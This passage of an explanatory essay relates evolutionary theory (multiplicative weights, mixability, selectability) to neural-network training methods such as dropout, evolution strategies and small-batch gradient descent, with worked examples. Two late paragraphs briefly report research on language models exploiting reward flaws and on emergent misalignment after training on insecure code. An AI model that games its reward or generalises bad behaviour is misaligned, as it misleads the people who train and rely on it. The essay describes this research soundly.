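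*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) identifies a gap in the original argument. The proof requires the loci to be independent in every generation, but selection itself creates associations between them. In the paper's example, a population starts with independent alleles, and after one generation 9.4 per cent of it has a certain genotype, compared with the 8.8 per cent expected under independence. If recombination is rare, the associations can become large even under weak selection.

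They repaired the result by crediting each allele with the mean fitness of its actual carriers, instead of the mean it would have with random partners. An allele's frequency then follows multiplicative weights exactly, for any strength of selection and any rate of recombination, as long as selection acts before recombination. If recombination comes first, the credit is a mixture of the two means. The repaired result is more general but less surprising, since an allele's share of the next generation must depend on how many offspring its carriers leave.

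Meir and Parkes also showed how little the guarantee about the best expert implies for fitness. Over T generations, a population's average fitness is at least

(average fitness of allele i's carriers) − s² − ln(n)/T,

where n is the number of alleles at the locus. With s = 0.05, two alleles and 1,000 generations, the shortfall is at most about 0.003. But the comparison uses the partners that allele i actually had. Once b has taken over in the example, a carrier of A would have a fitness of only 0.97. The population therefore meets the guarantee at a fitness of 1.03, although AB would have 1.05.

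Meir and Parkes conclude that the outcome can be as bad as the worst local maximum (a local maximum is a genotype that replacing any single allele cannot improve). They also simulated 1,000 random tables with eight alleles at one locus and five at the other. Most populations did not end up with the fittest combination. Stronger selection made populations settle on a combination sooner, but that combination was no fitter on average.

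### Does the rule preserve diversity?

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) reported the finding as evidence that evolution favours diversity as well as fitness. *Sex as an Algorithm* describes the formula behind this claim. In each generation, the new allele frequencies at a locus maximise the sum of two terms: the alleles' fitness accumulated over all past generations, and the entropy of the frequencies (a measure of diversity) multiplied by a large constant of about 1/s.

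The entropy term's large multiplier stays constant while accumulated fitness keeps growing, so the term matters less over time. Suppose two alleles start out equally common, s is 0.01, and one allele's m is always 0.5 higher than the other's. The better allele reaches a frequency of about 73 per cent after 200 generations and 99 per cent after 1,000. Weak selection still removes diversity, and the entropy term describes how slowly it does so.

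Chastain and colleagues also proved that many tables of fitnesses have equilibria at which several alleles of each gene coexist. The example has one when A is at 20 per cent and B at 60 per cent, where all four alleles have a mean fitness of 1.018. But this equilibrium is unstable, so a small disturbance sends the population towards AB or ab. Barton (2016) states in lecture notes that populations with one copy of each gene and constant fitnesses end up with a single allele at each locus. With two copies, selection can preserve both alleles if heterozygotes are the fittest.

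The formula refers to all past generations because an allele's current odds against its rival are its starting odds multiplied by one factor for every generation since. The order of multiplication makes no difference, and the next change still depends only on the present population. The reference to past generations caused further puzzlement, and the evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns told Quanta Magazine that it was "wildly implausible" for every past generation to contribute equally to the next.

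Barton, Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão commented on *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, the published version of the work. According to IST Austria's summary, they pointed out that selection has several mathematically equivalent descriptions, just as Newton's laws and the principle of least action both describe mechanics. They also noted that asexual populations follow multiplicative weights, with whole genotypes in place of alleles. The rule therefore cannot by itself explain why sex is so common.

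*Sex as an Algorithm* replies that the asexual case is trivial, whereas under sex each gene separately adjusts its own alleles in a context that the other genes create. This difference is real, but it comes from recombination, not the algorithm. Other biologists doubted that the result would prove fruitful. The model leaves out mutation, and Barton told Quanta Magazine that such theorems are "tools for getting intuition", which nobody can really test against living populations.

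### Dropout

Mixability partly inspired dropout, which randomly switches off units in a neural network during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout as a remedy for units that are useful only alongside several specific others. These combinations often work on the training examples but fail on new ones.

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) compare the method with sexual reproduction. A gene that is not reliably inherited with a large set of partners has to be useful alone or with a few others, and they argue that the same holds for a unit when other units are dropped at random during training. They also compare ten conspiracies of five people with one conspiracy of fifty. The large one can succeed if there is plenty of time to rehearse and conditions stay the same, but the small ones are more likely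 to keep working if conditions change.

A small network shows how dropout changes what training prefers. Suppose two hidden units both output 1, the network's answer is w₁ + w₂, and the correct answer is 1. Dropout keeps each unit with probability one-half and, in a common version, doubles the output of any unit it keeps, so that the average output does not change. Taking half the squared error as the loss, the average over the four possible networks is

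(1 − w₁ − w₂)²/2 + (w₁² + w₂²)/2.

| w₁ and w₂ | Loss of the complete network | Average loss under dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent would not change any of the three networks, because each already gives the right answer. Under dropout, the first is by far the worst, because its large weights cancel only when both units are present. Dropout is meant to discourage this kind of dependence.

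The preference makes the complete network less accurate. Dropout would shrink both weights from 0.5 to 1/3, which lowers the average loss to about 0.17 but also lowers the complete network's answer from 1 to 2/3. With nine such units instead of two, the answer would be 0.9. A network can therefore become robust while giving up less accuracy when many units contribute to its answer.

Srivastava and colleagues tested dropout on images, speech, text and genetic data, and it improved performance on new examples in every data set. For handwritten digits, the lowest earlier error for a standard network without special pretraining was 1.60 per cent. A dropout network with the same type of unit reached 1.35 per cent, and further changes lowered this to 0.95 per cent. Dropout alone doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the networks also differed in size, and the later ones used a different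 type of unit and limited the size of their weights. The network with the lowest error had more than 65 million parameters and only 60,000 training images, which would normally lead to severe overfitting.

Srivastava and colleagues also examined individual units in a network that reconstructed images of digits. Units trained with dropout responded to recognisable strokes and spots, while units trained without it had no obvious meaning on their own. This is more direct evidence than the error rates that dropout makes units depend less on one another.

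The error rates have other possible explanations. Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as a way to average the predictions of many networks with little computation, since n units give 2ⁿ possible selections. In the two-unit example, dropout is also exactly equivalent to a penalty on large weights. All three accounts predict better performance on new examples, so that improvement cannot show that mixability is the reason.

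### Robustness to noise in the weights

Evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed networks, more thoroughly vary the other weights that a given weight is combined with. They improve the average score of the perturbed population, so they can select a region of settings that score well on average over a single excellent setting.

For example, suppose the score has two bell-shaped peaks, a narrow one with a height of 1 and a width of 0.1, and a broad one with a height of 0.8 and a width of 1. Random noise with a spread of 0.02 in one weight lowers the average score at the narrow peak only to 0.98. But if the peaks have the same widths in 20 directions and there is noise in all of them, the average is 0.68 at the narrow peak and still 0.80 at the broad one. Following the gradient at a single point, without averaging, would lead to the top of whichever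 peak is nearer, whether it is narrow or broad.

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect in networks that made a simulated humanoid walk. They trained some with an evolution strategy and others with a policy gradient method, then added random noise to the finished weights. The networks trained with the evolution strategy kept much more of their performance. The paper left open whether this robustness is useful for anything else, and a network that tolerates noise in its weights may not cope with a new task or an unfamiliar input.

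This question matters more now that researchers train language models with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues, discussed in an earlier section, found that models trained this way were less likely to exploit flaws in the reward than models trained by reinforcement learning, and that results varied less between runs. They suggest that it is harder for a distribution of networks to exploit a flaw than for a single network. That would follow if the exploit depended on exact weights, but the two training methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

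How strongly an evolution strategy favors broad peaks also depends on the amount of noise. When the noise is small enough that the averaged gradient matches the ordinary one, the strategy does not especially favor robust solutions.

### When batches disagree

Ordinary training keeps every weight in the network, but its mean gradient does not fully determine which solution it reaches. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) showed that finite steps on small batches add their own bias.

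The reason is visible with one weight and two batches. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the loss on each batch, let a prime mark the rate at which a slope changes with the weight, and let η be the learning rate. A step on the first batch followed by a step on the second moves the weight by approximately

−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²g₁g₂′.

The last term appears because the program computes the second slope after the first step has already moved the weight. With the batches in the opposite order, the last term is η²g₂g₁′, so the average over both orders is η²(g₁g₂)′/2. If the weight instead followed the mean slope continuously for the same length of time, the corresponding term would be η²[(g₁ + g₂)²]′/4. The difference between the two is

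−η²(g₁² + g₂²)′/4.

Training therefore moves the weight, on average, towards settings where the squared batch slopes are smaller. For any number of weights and batches, Smith and colleagues showed that the average path stays close to smooth descent on a modified loss:

training loss + (η/4) × (mean squared length of the batch gradients).

The mean squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of their mean plus their mean squared distance from it. If two settings have the same loss and the same mean gradient, the one whose batch gradients vary less therefore has the lower penalty.

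For example, suppose the input to the two-weight network is always 1, and the correct answer is 0 in one batch and 2 in the other. The average loss is lowest whenever w₁w₂ = 1.

| w₁ and w₂ | Average loss | Mean gradient | Gradients on the two batches | Mean squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2) | 4.25 |

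Gradient descent on both batches together would stay at either setting indefinitely. With separate steps on each batch, each step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², shrinking it, where η is the learning rate and e is the error on that batch, here about 1 or −1. If the weights start at 2 and 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, they will be near 1.38 and 0.73 after 10,000 steps and near 1 and 1 after 50,000, apart from small fluctuations.

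If the correct answer were always 1, both batch gradients would be zero at each setting, and the weights would not drift. So the penalty does not favor one solution over another among those that fit every example exactly, although it can influence which of them training reaches. The penalty also does not make training prefer weights that help on every input. A weight can keep helping on some inputs and hurting on others if no nearby setting with a similar loss has smaller batch gradients.

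Smith and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on an image classifier. Training with a very small learning rate makes the built-in penalty negligible and tends to give worse results on new images. Adding the penalty to the loss improved accuracy at small learning rates.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) computed every gradient from the whole training set and still matched the accuracy of ordinary training with small random batches on a standard set of images. Small batches are therefore not essential. But their method included an explicit penalty on gradient length, so the result is compatible with the view that small batches help partly by penalizing gradient length.

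Natural selection penalises variation in a similar way when conditions change over time. Suppose an allele's relative fitness is 1.1 in wet years and 0.9 in dry ones, while its rival's is always 1. Their average fitness is equal, but a wet year and a dry year together multiply the allele's ratio to its rival by 0.99, so after 50 of each the ratio has fallen by about 39 per cent. *Fruit of Preterition* explains that long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of fitness, which for small variations is roughly the average fitness minus half the variance. The penalty requires the whole population to face the same weather. If half the carriers had a wet year and half a dry one, every year, the allele would keep pace with its rival.

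### Can selection improve the supply of variation?

*Fruit of Preterition*, a set of notes from 2026, proposes that selection changes which variants become available as well as which of them succeed. A lineage whose common mutations happen to be useful would adapt faster when conditions changed, so over time evolution might favour genomes that are easier for selection to improve. The notes call this property selectability and the wider theory "Coalitional Darwinism".

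The obvious difficulty is that selection acts on present fitness, and any arrangement that pays off later may have a cost now. The notes answer with a noise-floor argument. In a population of effective size Nₑ, chance outweighs any fitness difference much smaller than 1/Nₑ. If greater adaptability costs s per generation but is worth a larger amount δ in the long run, the notes conclude that it can spread when

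1/δ ≤ Nₑ ≤ 1/s.

If the trait had a disadvantage of 0.0001 and a benefit of 0.01, the population would have to number between 100 and 10,000. In a smaller population, chance would outweigh the benefit, and in a larger one, selection would act against the disadvantage and remove the trait.

The limit on small fitness differences is standard population genetics, but the rest of the argument is a sketch, as the notes acknowledge. The formula leaves out how often the benefit arrives. If the trait lowers fitness by 0.0001, selection would take about 10,000 generations, even in a very large population, to reduce the trait's odds to a little over a third of their starting value. If the environment changed every 1,000 generations, the benefit would arrive long before selection had removed the trait, so the upper limit on population size would not apply.

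The notes also suggest that the noise floor helps explain why many chemical pathways in cells run through a shared core. If a mutation in an isolated pathway changed fitness by 0.0002 in a population of 1,000, chance would determine whether it spread. If a connection to the core made the effect ten times larger, selection could begin to act on it. But such a core might equally have evolved because it is efficient or easy to regulate, and the notes offer no test to distinguish these explanations.

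A more general objection is that selection for future adaptability is usually weak. A change to the genome normally spreads because it is already useful, and any improvement in later variation is a by-product. In sexual populations, recombination also separates an allele that improves variation elsewhere from the beneficial mutations it helped produce, so it gets little credit. The idea is more plausible for asexual organisms, or where the allele is very close on the chromosome to the genes it affects.

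Ordinary training has no recombination, which removes one obstacle, but it also has no competing lineages. Training does change the effects of later adjustments. In the two-weight network that started at 0.01, for example, the hundredfold growth of w₁ made changes in w₂ about 100 times as effective. Yet w₁ grew because each increase lowered the loss at the time, not because it would make w₂ more useful later. Evidence for selectability would have to show more, for example that networks trained on changing tasks become quicker to adapt to further changes of the same kind, and that immediate improvements in the loss do not explain why.

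In language models, training one behaviour will tend to change others that depend on the same weights, as selection on one trait changes traits that share its genes. A related conjecture is that this may partly explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Soubki and colleagues showed experimentally that unrewarded traits can spread along with rewarded ones, but they did not test whether earlier training had organised the connections between those traits, or whether the same mechanism produces emergent misalignment.
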